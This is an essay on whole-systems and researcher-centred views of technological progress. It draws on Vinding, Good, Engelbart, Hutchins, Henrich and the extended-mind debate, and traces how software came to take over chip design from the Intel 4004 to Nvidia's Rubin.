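# Whole-systems views of technology: do people and machines together, rather than human minds alone, carry technological progress?

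## The claim and the view it opposes

A whole-systems view of technology is the claim that people, tools, software, factories and institutions carry technological progress together, with human minds as one part. The rival, researcher-centred view is that the minds doing research are both the main driver of progress and its main limit. Much of the recent argument comes from people thinking about artificial intelligence, because the two views seem to lead to opposite forecasts of what will happen once machines can do research themselves. But the question is more general, and the design of a modern computer chip is a good example.

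### What makes a processor

In January 2026 Nvidia, the American company whose chips run most large AI systems, announced that a processor called Rubin had gone into production. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, the tiny switches on a chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. It is one of six chips that Nvidia designed to work as a single system. The effort took 15,000 engineer-years, according to a film shown at the launch and transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026). That figure is promotional and has no breakdown, but at face value it equals 5,000 engineers working for three years.

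Engineers could not have designed these chips by hand in that time. At 2,000 working hours a year, 15,000 engineer-years come to about 108 billion seconds. That is a third of a second for each transistor on the Rubin processor alone, with no time left for the other five chips. Instead, engineers copy standard blocks many times and leave most of the placing and wiring to software, which runs on computers full of earlier chips. Robots then place some 17,000 components on each circuit board that carries the finished processors.

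Nvidia also had a reason to redesign all six chips at once. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the audience that Moore's law, the long-run pattern in which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, "has largely slowed". Rubin has only 1.6 times as many transistors as its predecessor, but Huang said it calculates five times as fast, and he credited the difference to changing every part of the system together.

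AI has recently taken over some of the engineers' remaining work. Whenever Nvidia moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw its standard cell library, the 2,500 to 3,000 small ready-made circuits from which designers assemble a chip. This used to take eight engineers about ten months. A program now does it overnight on a single processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*. William Dally, the Nvidia chief scientist who gave those figures, added that AI is still a long way from designing a chip without people.

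Rubin required both the engineers and the software. Neither side of the argument denies this, but they disagree about what follows from it.

### Vinding's two models

The philosopher Magnus Vinding describes the disagreement in *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* (2022). He begins by distinguishing two senses of "intelligence". The narrow sense refers to individual cognitive abilities, roughly what IQ tests are meant to measure, and the broad sense refers to the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Cognitive abilities help people achieve goals, so the broad sense includes the narrow one, but people disagree about how much else it includes. Constructing a large building or sending a spaceship to the Moon takes clever people, but it also takes many things other than cleverness.

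Vinding's Model 1 is a strong form of the researcher-centred view. In this model, individual human cognitive abilities are by far the main driver of economic and technological progress, and by far its main bottleneck. A bottleneck is an input whose scarcity limits the pace, so adding more of the other inputs helps little. In Model 2, a whole-systems view, human cognition is an important bottleneck but one among many, including manufacturing and energy supply.

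He then applies both models to history. In 20,000 BC they barely differ, because people had few tools and almost no growth. By 1500 they do differ. Model 1 focuses on the share of human mental abilities that machines have surpassed, which was still zero. Model 2 focuses on how much the whole stock of tools contributes, and existing instruments, harvesting tools and mining gear already largely determined which new tools anyone could build. By 2020 machines calculate, simulate, transport and manufacture on a vast scale, and in Model 2 humans have become one node in a network. Vinding allows that they may still be the most significant node, a large concession that leaves the two models differing in degree about the present.

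The two models differ much more sharply about the future. Vinding uses 2040 as an arbitrary example. If machines surpass people in enough mental abilities, then on Model 1 human abilities no longer limit progress, and the economy might start to double in months or weeks. On Model 2, progress continues roughly along existing trends because the other bottlenecks remain and limit it more than before. Vinding finds Model 2 more plausible, partly because growth rates have been falling while computers have been improving.

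His examples of people whose views mostly resemble Model 1 are the statistician I. J. Good, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, and three writers on the risks of AI: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Anna Salamon. His examples for Model 2 are the software engineer Ramez Naam, the economist Bryan Caplan, the AI researcher François Chollet, the forecaster Theodore Modis, and the writers Max More and Tim Tyler. He grants that neither model fits anyone perfectly.

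One reader objected that Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, which is the broad sense. Another answered that the danger Yudkowsky describes, a superintelligent program with only a little ability to influence the world, makes sense only if "superintelligent" is meant in the narrow sense. Vinding gave a more useful reply than either, that people belong under Model 1 if they see only a small distance between the two senses, whichever definition they use. Yudkowsky's scenario places him fairly clearly under Model 1 by that test, since the program in it starts with almost nothing except mental ability.

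### Good's intelligence explosion

The two views clash most directly over a scenario from Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

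Good's argument starts from what a machine can do and ends with a claim about speed, so it needs two more premises. The first is that design is what limits machines, so that a better designer soon means a better machine. The second is that each round of improvement makes the next at least as easy, since otherwise the gains shrink and the process gradually stops.

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding disputes the premise about design. He argues that new machines already come from a large system of advanced tools, in which human ingenuity is one component, though one that plays many roles. If a million times as many agents suddenly began working on better software, he argues, hardware production and energy would soon limit them, and they would again have to advance the entire economy. This is a fair objection to an endless explosion, but a weaker one to a large, finite explosion, because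 it leaves open how far software alone could improve before other limits took hold. A thousandfold improvement that then stalled would still seem like an explosion to most people.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge argued, by contrast, that the creation of superhuman intellect was the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, the world would get a glut of technical riches and never properly absorb them. He quoted an account of a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann about the ever-accelerating progress of technology, and judged that von Neumann was still thinking of normal progress.

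### Four questions in one phrase

Both sides argue about what "carries" or "drives" progress, and these verbs run together at least four questions:

- *Dependence*: could anyone make the next generation of technology without this input?
- *Automation share*: how much of the work do machines do, counted in steps, hours, cost or value?
- *Feedback strength*: how much does an improvement in tools speed up the making of the next improvement?
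- *Bottleneck*: which input is so scarce that it limits the pace?

Nearly all research depends on electricity, but a shortage of electricity holds back very little of it. Chip designers, laboratories and factories depend on it completely, and research would stop the same day if the supply failed. Yet a country that doubled its supply would not double its discoveries, because most researchers already have all the power they can use.

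In some data centres, however, electricity does limit compute, the computing power available for running experiments and for training and using AI models. Huang told his audience that a data centre costing $50 billion can draw only one gigawatt, so its owner's revenue depends on how much work the chips do per watt. An input can be plentiful in one place and scarce in another, and it can become scarce over time as other inputs grow.

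The automation share is just as hard to pin down, because it depends on the unit. Nvidia's program that produces a cell library overnight saves eighty engineer-months, which looks like near-total automation of that one job. But the saving is less than one part in two thousand of the Vera Rubin project's 15,000 engineer-years, even before subtracting the time engineers spent building the program. If the unit is transistors placed, software does almost all the work.

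Feedback is easy to demonstrate. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported Nvidia's finding that two programs for checking chip designs run 1.5 times faster on Vera, the general-purpose processor that accompanies Rubin. This year's chip therefore speeds up some of the work on its successors. The strength of the feedback matters far more than its existence. If a 10 per cent gain in tools led to a further gain of 5 per cent, then 2.5, and so on, the total gain would level off at 20 per cent. If each gain instead led to a slightly larger one, progress would keep accelerating.

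Vinding's evidence addresses the four questions separately. He argues that if combustion engines or telecommunications had vanished in 1950, growth would have turned negative until people had reinvented them and put them back into wide use, which establishes dependence. His description of machines at work in 2020 concerns the automation share, and his remark that in 1500 the latest tools were already helping to build the next ones concerns feedback. But his forecast for 2040 rests on bottlenecks, and these three points don't show where the bottlenecks lie. For that he needs separate evidence, such as the slowing of growth.

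*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) takes the researcher-centred side and at least addresses the right question. It argues that human judgement limits the rate of scientific progress because judgement has to proceed in sequence, whereas computation can run in parallel. This is true of a single scientist but less obvious for a field, where a thousand scientists can judge a thousand things at once. The same passage attributes the rarity of long, risky projects to incentives that push scientists towards safe, incremental work. Those incentives come from institutions, so part of the limit on progress lies outside human minds.

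### Why neither view settles the forecast

People who think the whole system carries progress have forecast both steady growth and an explosion, and so have people who think minds carry it, though the first view seems to suggest steady growth and the second an explosion.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil considers the whole system and expects acceleration, because the methods that come out of one stage are used to create the next. Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, calls a "hard takeoff", a sudden runaway in machine intelligence, unlikely even if somebody builds a strong AI. He accepts that companies such as Intel use their own chips to design better ones, but he still expects steady growth.

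The researcher-centred side is also divided over how much to expect from AI. MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, adopts Good's argument in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* and expects an explosion once machines can do the designing. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, also thinks that exceptional minds are decisive, and for that reason he expected much less from AI. In March 2025, in *The Einstein AI model*, he responded to a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could pack a century of discoveries into five or ten years. Wolf argued that science advances through questions nobody else has thought of or dared to ask, and that the models of the time were "yes-men on servers". In remarks reported by Fortune (2025), he said that mastering the game of Go is impressive but that inventing such a game is the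 bigger challenge.

| | Expects steady growth, or little from AI | Expects acceleration or an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| **The whole system carries progress** | Naam, Vinding: tools already build tools, and other limits keep growth steady | Kurzweil: tools already build tools, so each stage comes faster |
| **Researchers' minds carry progress** | Wolf: AI does not supply the minds that matter | Good, MIRI: machines will supply better minds, which removes the limit |

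Kurzweil and Naam agree about dependence and agree that a feedback loop exists, but they disagree about how strong the loop is. Wolf and Good agree that minds set the pace, but they disagree about whether machines can replace those minds. The view of what carries progress does not determine the forecast in either row.

The table also includes two people whom Vinding had trouble classifying, the economist Robin Hanson and the engineer Eric Drexler. Both doubt that a single self-improving machine will set off an explosion and expect AI to be spread across a broad economy of systems, which sounds like Model 2, but they also think explosively fast growth is quite likely, which sounds like Model 1. They are hard to classify only because each of Vinding's models combines a view of what carries progress with a forecast. When the view and the forecast are classified separately, Hanson and Drexler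 belong next to Kurzweil.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, regard the prominent debates over AI's future as philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, more than about the machines themselves. One point of dispute they identify is the assumed trajectory of technological development, which is where Kurzweil and Naam disagree. Fisher and Severini are probably right about how people come to hold these positions. But the strength of feedback and the share of the work that machines do are both quantities, and for chips and software there are records from which to estimate them.

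## People and their tools as one system

Any estimate of how much machines contribute to technology depends on what one counts as the worker and what one counts as the tool. Psychologists have usually studied what a person can remember, calculate or infer, and treated pencils, charts and computers as part of the surroundings. Whole-systems writers instead treat a person together with their tools, or a crew together with its instruments, as a single system that has the ability and does the job.

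Few people can multiply 721,269,127 by 422,599,421 in their heads, but most people who went to school can do it on paper. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2015) used this example in a set of slides and remarked how strange it is that wood pulp and graphite should add to anyone's intellectual capability. The brain is the same with or without paper, so someone who studied only the brain would miss the difference. Paper alone isn't enough either, since a person who had never learned long multiplication would gain little from it.

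### Engelbart's trained human

Nielsen's slides were about the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) turned the same observation into a plan for research at the Stanford Research Institute in California. Engelbart sorted the ways in which a culture extends people's basic abilities into four classes:

- *Artefacts*: physical objects for handling materials or symbols.
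- *Language*: the concepts into which a person divides the world, and the symbols that stand for them.
- *Methodology*: the procedures and strategies with which a person organises the work.
- *Training*: the practice that a person needs before the other three are any use.

Engelbart's unit of study was the H-LAM/T system (Human using Language, Artefacts and Methodology, in which he is Trained). One of his examples is writing a memo. A person can plan, work out and compose a one-paragraph memo mentally, and needs tools only to produce and distribute it. For a long memo, the person uses pencil and paper at every stage, for outlines and successive drafts. Engelbart therefore credited the ability to write memos to the whole system.

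He also argued that a new tool changes much more than the task it was built for. He imagined a typewriter with a stylus that could copy any passage already typed. Besides saving retyping, it would let a writer rearrange old drafts easily. The writer could then begin with a disorderly draft, hold a more complicated argument together, and keep files that used to be too much trouble, and each of these habits would make others practical. Measuring the machine by the minutes of typing it saved would underestimate it, which is a problem for every attempt to state the machines' share of the work as a single percentage.

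Engelbart then asked where the apparent intelligence of a computer comes from. A programmer could break the machine's behaviour into simpler operations, a logic designer could break those into circuits, and a physicist could go further, but none of them would reach a layer that contained the intelligence. He concluded that it comes from how simple parts are organised, and he thought the same was true of people with tools. "What possesses the amplified intelligence is the resulting H-LAM/T system," he wrote. He did not think tools raised anyone's native intelligence.

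Engelbart suspected that the means by which people handle symbols outside their heads shape both their language and their thinking. He found it hard to imagine the effects of a much better tool, so in his one experiment he tried a much worse one, a pencil tied to a brick. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, he reports that a short sentence took 7 seconds on a typewriter, 20 seconds in ordinary handwriting and 65 seconds with the brick. Hurrying with the brick made the letters bigger, and at the larger size the sentence took 42 seconds and ran on to a separate sheet.

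So a bad tool made the same person about three times slower. Engelbart speculated that a civilisation with only brick-pencils would have kept different records, calculated less and ended up with different concepts, but he claimed only a little intuitive support for this. His caution was justified, because the timings measure writing speed and don't bear directly on the quality of thought, and Babylonian scribes did a good deal of mathematics by pressing reeds into wet clay.

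Engelbart wanted to test the larger idea in practice. He proposed having four to six people build tools for computer programming and get good at whatever programming their own research required. He chose programming mainly because his researchers were programmers themselves, so they could use every improvement in their own work. Programs are also easy to test, since they either run or don't, and programmers already had computers. He expected the gains to be obvious without careful measurement, and advised bringing in more science if nothing showed after a year or so. In his 1963 version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, he complained that people who think about computers as aids usually picture a "one-pass improvement", and so miss the further gains when better tools help people think of better ways to use tools.

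The group did get built. Engelbart and English (1968), in *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect*, described twelve display consoles running off one shared computer, most of them in the researchers' own offices. The staff were moving their plans, programs, notes and reports on to the system, which they had developed over five years and through three earlier computers. They had also compared pointing devices and found the mouse, developed in this laboratory, better than a light pen or a joystick. This is good evidence that a small team can do its daily work with the tools it is building. But a comparison of pointing devices does not show whether each version of the system made the next one quicker to build. The institute that carries on Engelbart's work also complains, in *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*, that later research and markets fell far short of what he had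 in mind.

### A crew and its instruments

Engelbart mostly had in mind one person at a desk. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins treated a whole crew as the unit of study, based on his research into navigation on the bridges of US Navy ships. Near land, the crew has to work out the ship's position every few minutes. Sailors on each side of the ship sight landmarks and report their bearings, another sailor records them, and a plotter draws each bearing as a line on the chart and finds the ship's position where the lines cross.

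No member of the team does the whole calculation, and some of it took place long before the voyage, when surveyors drew the chart and instrument makers marked the scales. Hutchins treated this as one computation that passes through people, instruments and paper. He argued that a person with a tool has very different cognitive properties from the person alone, and that one can't predict a group's abilities from those of its members, because much depends on how they divide the work.

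Hutchins wrote that two heads are not always better than one. When he simulated groups on a computer, more communication sometimes made a group worse at its task. How a crew trains its members also matters. In a report that Hutchins co-wrote, novices begin with the simplest jobs, which involve gathering information, and then move through the team along the same path that the information takes. The senior people have therefore done most of the junior jobs and can notice mistakes in them.

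### Collective brains

The largest unit of this kind is a whole society. In *Innovation in the Collective Brain*, Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich (2016) argue that new ideas come mainly from luck, from combining existing ideas and from small improvements, and that all three depend on how many people learn from one another. On this account, exceptional inventors are people who happen to encounter many different ideas. That would explain why two people often arrive at the same idea at about the same time, as Darwin and Wallace did with natural selection.

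The mathematics comes from an earlier paper by Henrich, *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). Suppose that each new generation has N learners, and that all of them try to copy the most skilled person in the generation before. Most of them fall short, typically by an amount α. But copies vary, by an amount β, and now and then a learner does better than the model. The more learners there are, the better the best copy is likely to be. Under Henrich's assumptions, average skill changes in each generation by

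−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of the population. Skill therefore grows only if N is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577), and decays if N is smaller. To take illustrative numbers, a skill for which α is eight times β lasts in a population above about 1,700, while a slightly harder one, with a ratio of nine, needs about 4,500. A society that shrinks or loses contact with its neighbours should lose its hardest skills first and keep the easy ones.

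Henrich thought that this had happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago, and its population was perhaps 4,000 by the time Europeans arrived. Tasmanians then had about two dozen kinds of tool, whereas people across the strait had those and hundreds more. Archaeologists have found bone tools in older Tasmanian sites but none in recent ones, so the islanders seem to have stopped making tools that their ancestors made. But this is only one case, and people can also drop a tool because they no longer need it.

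Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared population and toolkit size in ten island societies in *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania*. Islands suit this comparison because the sea makes it fairly clear who learns from whom. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of fishing and foraging tool. Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71, or about five and a half times as many for 250 times the population. The relation is loose in the middle of the range, where the Trobriand Islands had 19 kinds for 8,000 people and Yap had 43 for fewer than 5,000. Causation could also run partly the other way, because better fishing tools feed more people.

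In *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen and colleagues rejected the argument that larger populations sustain more complex technology. They objected that the models assume learners copy the most skilled person in the population, whereas in the small societies that anthropologists have studied, children learn many skills from their parents and other relatives. If so, a larger population, with more experts to copy, brings less benefit. They also pointed out that studies of hunter-gatherers have generally found no link between population size and toolkits, and that the risk of running out of food better predicts which groups have elaborate tools. Henrich and his co-workers replied that the relevant number is how many people learn from one another, which a census of an ethnic group does not measure.

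That reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since few records exist of who learned from whom in the past. Experiments help a little. In *Sociality Influences Cultural Complexity*, Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues had people learn to use an image-editing program over ten laboratory "generations". Skill improved across generations when learners could see the work of five predecessors, but not when they could see only one. So the mechanism is real, at least for a short computer task. How much of the history of technology it explains is still open, and the archaeological evidence is too thin to help much.

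If the collective-brain account is right, though, it counts strongly against Vinding's Model 1, in which individual cognitive ability is by far the main driver of progress. It counts much less against the milder view that human minds together set the pace. The N in Henrich's formula is a number of people, so somebody who thinks that researchers drive progress can accept the whole account and conclude that the world needs more researchers.

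### Tyler's self-improving civilisation

Tim Tyler, one of Vinding's examples for Model 2, goes furthest in treating people and machines as one system. In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* he argues that Good's scenario requires only an intelligent system that can modify itself, not an ultraintelligent machine, and that the "man-machine civilisation" is already such a system. His evidence is that people already depend on machines to design and build processors. He thought this civilisation was the existence proof of an intelligent self-improving system that Eric Drexler had asked for.

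Tyler anticipated the reply that humans design today's machines and that humans aren't getting any cleverer. He called this a fallacy, because networks of people and machines do the designing, and both the machines and the networks are improving. He was thinking of programming, where he had started out writing machine code by hand in 32 kilobytes of memory. By the time of the essay, compilers and automatic tools for reorganising code had taken over most of the drudgery. He expected people to drop out of the process gradually, reviewing the machines' code less and less often, with no sudden jump. He also mocked the idea that brain-computer interfaces lie in the future, since keyboards, mice, eyes and hands have connected brains to computers for decades.

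In *Self-Improving Systems Are Here Already*, Tyler narrows the claim to companies and other organisations. He names three that he thought most likely to grow explosively: Google, the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates and the US National Security Agency. Each has a large stock of private software that it improves over the years, which Tyler compares to an organisation's genes. Human brains are the component that is hard to upgrade, but a company can replace them one at a time by automating their work. A company can also own property and sign contracts, which a robot can't, so Tyler expected companies to become the dominant self-improving systems.

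Tyler is right that such a system exists, but partly because his standard is low enough to include a bakery that improves its recipes every year. An explosion needs strong feedback, and his examples only make it plausible that there is some. Companies also decline and fail, and some of their apparent self-improvement is new companies replacing old ones. This makes the civilisation a better candidate than the individual firm.

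### Is the tool part of the thinking?

Engelbart, Hutchins and Tyler all write as if intelligence or thinking belonged to the combined system. Many philosophers think this is a mistake. The dispute started with *The Extended Mind* (1998), in which Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that thinking sometimes extends beyond the head. One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit a gap. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, and turning it in the imagination takes about a second, so players turn shapes on the screen to see whether they fit. Clark and Chalmers proposed that a process that would count as thinking in the head should count as thinking wherever it happens.

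Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he learns in a notebook. He looks up a museum's address before walking there, while his counterpart Inga remembers it. They held that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga, and that Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) and later work that this confuses coupling with constitution, because a tool can interact constantly with a thinker without being part of the thinking. They pointed out that the kidneys depend on the heart to pump the blood they filter, but that doesn't mean the heart filters blood. They parodied the inference by imagining someone explaining that a pencil thought two and two make four because it was coupled to a mathematician. They also gave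 reasons for holding that thinking happens only in the brain. Human memory has features that notebooks lack, such as a tendency to recall the first and last items of a list best, and marks on paper have meaning only because people gave it to them.

Clark replied that a single neuron doesn't think either, so it is no objection that a pencil doesn't think by itself. This answers the joke but leaves open whether the brain and the pencil together make up a single thinker. Even if Clark and Chalmers are right about Otto, their argument covers few of the tools that matter for technology, because they required a tool to be constantly at hand and its contents to be trusted automatically. An engineer who runs a chip-design program rightly checks the output carefully instead of trusting it automatically.

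The claim that tools literally think therefore looks weak, but the whole-systems view doesn't need it. Engelbart's times of 20 and 65 seconds are the same whether or not the brick is part of anyone's mind. An explanation of where a ship's position came from has to include the chart, even if the chart only records other people's thinking. Engelbart's statement that the system possesses the intelligence also holds in the sense he gave it, that a person with tools shows more of what we call intelligence than a person without them. Hutchins's description of the crew as a computational system holds too, though calling the crew's work "cognition" depends on a definition that Adams and Aizawa reject.

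### Which part does the inventing?

A harder objection is that one part of the system may do all the inventing, even if the whole system is the right thing to describe. Galileo needed a telescope to find the moons of Jupiter, but he was the one who found them. Engelbart agreed with this more than his slogans suggest, since the tools in his framework make the inventor much better at inventing but don't invent anything themselves. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* he assumed that when somebody solves a complex problem, the key decision comes from the state of that person's mind, and that everything the system has done up to then serves to bring the mind to that state. In the 1963 version, he listed the human's roles in the system, which include policy maker, goal setter, supervisor and janitor.

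Hutchins has the best counterexample. One ship's gyrocompass failed as it was entering harbour, and the crew suddenly had to do several extra sums for every bearing. At first different people did different parts each time, but after a while the crew settled into an efficient division of the arithmetic. This small but real invention seems to have had no inventor. Hutchins's *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (1991) argues from recordings that nobody planned it, that each man adjusted to what the others were handing him, and that the team was using the solution before any of its members understood it.

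This is good evidence that inventing can be spread over several people. It isn't evidence that machines share in it, because the instruments contributed nothing new and people made all the adjustments. The same reply applies to collective brains, since the learners who improve on what they copy are human. Tyler's examples do include machines, but the programs he describes carried out routine work that people had specified. So the objection defeats the claim that the tools of Engelbart's time, or of Tyler's, were inventors too, but not the claim that groups invent things that no member thought of alone. Tyler's remaining argument is that the inventing part can be replaced, as a company automates one job after another. That is a prediction about what machines will be able to do, and choosing a larger unit of study isn't enough to support it.

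Knowing where the inventing happens is not enough to know what limits its pace. Suppose a designer thinks of an improvement in the morning but has to wait until the next day for a simulation to show whether it works. The designer did the inventing, but a faster computer would still bring the next invention sooner.

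## How each generation of computers is used to build the next

Much of the calculation needed to design the first microprocessors was small enough to do by hand. The dependence claim is that nobody could now make the next generation of chips without computers of roughly the present kind. The best way to check this is to look at what computers calculate at each step of making a chip.

### Machines that make machines

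People used machines to build machines long before computers existed. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx described how nineteenth-century industry outgrew the craftsmen who built its machines. The parts had become too big for hand tools and the iron too hard to work by hand, so industry had "to construct machines by machines". This required enormous but controllable power, which the steam engine supplied, and a way to cut accurate planes and cylinders. Henry Maudslay solved the second problem with the slide rest, a lathe carriage that holds the cutting tool and guides it along the metal, as a worker's hand used to do. Steam engines could then drive the boring machines that, Marx wrote, were needed to make the cylinders of large steam engines.

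Marx thought skilled people were just as necessary as tools. Watt and Arkwright could put their inventions into practice, he wrote, only because there were already plenty of trained mechanics to build them. In his account, as long as craftsmen made the machines, the slow growth in the number of craftsmen limited how fast machinery could spread.

### Drawing a chip by hand

Intel's 4004, the first microprocessor, came out in 1971 with 2,300 transistors. Draftsmen drew its layout on five sheets of paper, one for each manufacturing step, according to Technologizer's *4004!* (2011). Workers then traced each sheet at a much larger scale on to glass covered with a film called Rubylith and cut away the unwanted parts. Optical equipment shrank this pattern to make a mask, the stencil through which light prints a pattern on the silicon. One or two engineers with slide rules or calculators typically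 designed an early chip, according to the Computer History Museum's *Designing Integrated Circuits*. Federico Faggin and Masatoshi Shima had working samples of the 4004 and its companion chips within nine months, according to EEJournal.

People could not lay out chips by hand for long. Lattin (1979), in *VLSI Design Methodology*, reported from Intel that one layout designer completed five to ten transistors a day, including checking and correction. At that rate, the 4004 would take one person about a year. A chip with 100,000 transistors, which Lattin expected by 1982, would take 60 years of labour to lay out and another 60 to debug. Laying out the 336 billion transistors of Nvidia's Rubin at the same rate would take about 200 million years of labour.

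That last figure overstates the time hand work would take, because nobody would draw every transistor separately. Designers of Intel's 8086 drew only 6,600 of its 29,000 transistors and copied the rest. Lattin proposed more copying, and thought that drawing one transistor in ten or twenty would cut the 60 years to five. Today's standard cells take this much further. But each copy of a cell still has to be placed and wired to the others, and for most of a processor's logic the wiring is different everywhere.

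Lattin was right about the size of the chips. Intel's 80286, released in 1982, had 134,000 transistors. Gordon Moore had worried in 1965 that designers might not keep up with the growth he was predicting. *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (2016), by Pat Gelsinger, who managed the design of the later 486, and three other engineers, describes how Intel coped. The company could not hire exponentially more engineers, so at each generation its staff wrote or borrowed software for whichever task had become most painful.

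| Processor | Year | Transistors | How the layout came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 4004 | 1971 | 2,300 | Draftsmen drew it on paper |
| Intel 80286 | 1982 | 134,000 | Engineers wrote a program describing the chip, then turned most of it into circuits by hand |
| Intel 80386 | 1985 | 275,000 | Software arranged the control logic; people designed the data path |
| Intel 486 | 1989 | 1.2 million | Software turned the written description of the control logic into a layout; people designed the data path |
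| Intel Pentium | 1993 | 3.1 million | As for the 486, with better software to help with the data path |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 336 billion | Software does most of the placing and wiring |

(The data path is the part of a processor that does the arithmetic, and the control logic tells it what to do when.)

Gelsinger and his co-authors are describing their own achievements, and they admit that some of their memories may be wrong. They also can't show what a much larger team could have done without the software. But they had considered that option for the 486, whose design team eventually reached about 100 people, and they doubted that Intel could afford, find, train or manage enough people.

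### From a written description to a layout

Engineers now begin designing a processor by writing text in a hardware description language. The text specifies what value each storage element on the chip should hold after every tick of the clock, given the values before it. In 1978, Intel's engineers wrote a program that described the behaviour of circuits they had already drawn. For the 80286, they wrote the program first and derived the circuits from it. This let some engineers concentrate on whether the logic was correct while others worked on how long the signals took.

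The software for the steps that follow is called electronic design automation, or EDA, and it is first used for simulation. A computer runs the description as a program, one tick at a time, and engineers look for cases in which the chip would do the wrong thing. In the 1970s they could simulate circuits of a few hundred transistors and checked the rest by hand. Computers cannot try every case on a modern chip. A circuit that takes in two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and trying a billion billion of them every second would take around ten trillion years. Engineers therefore choose tests that cover as many situations as possible, and run as many as they have computers for. At Intel these simulations took more than 80 per cent of all the computing, according to Gelsinger and colleagues. Errors still get through, such as the Pentium's rare mistake in division, which became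 a business crisis for Intel.

Chip designers also made progress by reducing the amount of computing they needed. For the Pentium, Gadi Singer worked out how to have software extract the logic of a hand-designed circuit and compare it mathematically with the written description, which removed the need to simulate those circuits. This reduction came from his idea for combining two existing programs, which counts in favour of the researcher-centred view, though the idea would have been useless without the programs.

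Next, logic synthesis software translates the description into gates, small circuits for operations such as AND and OR, and looks for a smaller arrangement that does the same thing. Suppose a signal should be on when A and B are on, or when A and C are on. Built literally, this takes two AND gates and an OR gate. Requiring A together with either B or C has the same effect and takes only one of each. Intel's system broke the chip's control logic into blocks, simplified each block in this way, and then chose gates from a library of ready-made cells.

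A person can simplify one expression, but a chip has millions of them, and any change to the description means simplifying some of them again. On the 80286, engineers translated the description into circuits by hand, typed in the circuits, then compared their behaviour with the description signal by signal. They had to make every later change in both the description and the circuits.

The software then has to decide where on the chip each cell goes. Even 20 cells in a single row can go in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and by the late 1980s Intel's programs were arranging blocks of several thousand. Intel took one method, simulated annealing, from researchers at Berkeley. The program starts with some arrangement, makes small random changes, and keeps those that shorten the wiring. Early on it also keeps some changes that lengthen the wiring, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre arrangement,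 but it gradually accepts fewer of them. Gelsinger and his colleagues thought the idea "rather chaotic at best" until they saw the results, which improved the longer they ran the program on an IBM mainframe.

Routing software then finds a path for every wire through several layers of metal, so that no two wires touch where they shouldn't. Almost every gate's output needs a wire, so a chip with billions of gates has billions of wires.

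Software then checks the chip's timing. A signal has to get from one storage element to the next before the clock ticks again, which at the first Pentium's 60 megahertz means within about 17 billionths of a second. The software adds up the delays along the paths and finds the slowest, which limits the speed of the whole chip. On the 80286, engineers found most of the slow paths only once they had a finished chip. They slowed the clock until everything worked, then sped it up again and stretched single ticks to see which operation was running late. Intel started using timing software after other manufacturers of the 80286 found ways to make it run faster than Intel's own.

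These steps all affect one another. Fixing a slow path may mean moving some cells, which changes the wires and therefore the timing of other paths, so the software repeats the steps many times. This is the main reason hand work can't replace it. Enough draftsmen might conceivably finish one layout, but not the dozens needed to find a good one.

### Correcting the masks

Workers used to cut more or less the shape of the layout into the film. The 4004's smallest features were 10 micrometres wide, far larger than the wavelength of light, so they printed much as drawn. Features on a modern chip are much smaller, and light spreads as it passes through the fine openings in the mask, so corners come out rounded, lines come out too thin or break, and neighbouring lines run together. Chipmakers compensate by distorting the mask so that it prints the shape they want.

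To find the right distortion, software simulates how the mask would print, compares the result with the intended pattern, moves the edges of the shapes slightly, and simulates again. In *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the conventional method took 16 rounds to produce a finished mask. A modern chip has trillions of these shapes. Copying helps less than it does in layout because the shapes around a cell change how it prints (*MaskOpt*, 2025), so a correction that works for a cell in one place may be wrong for the same cell elsewhere.

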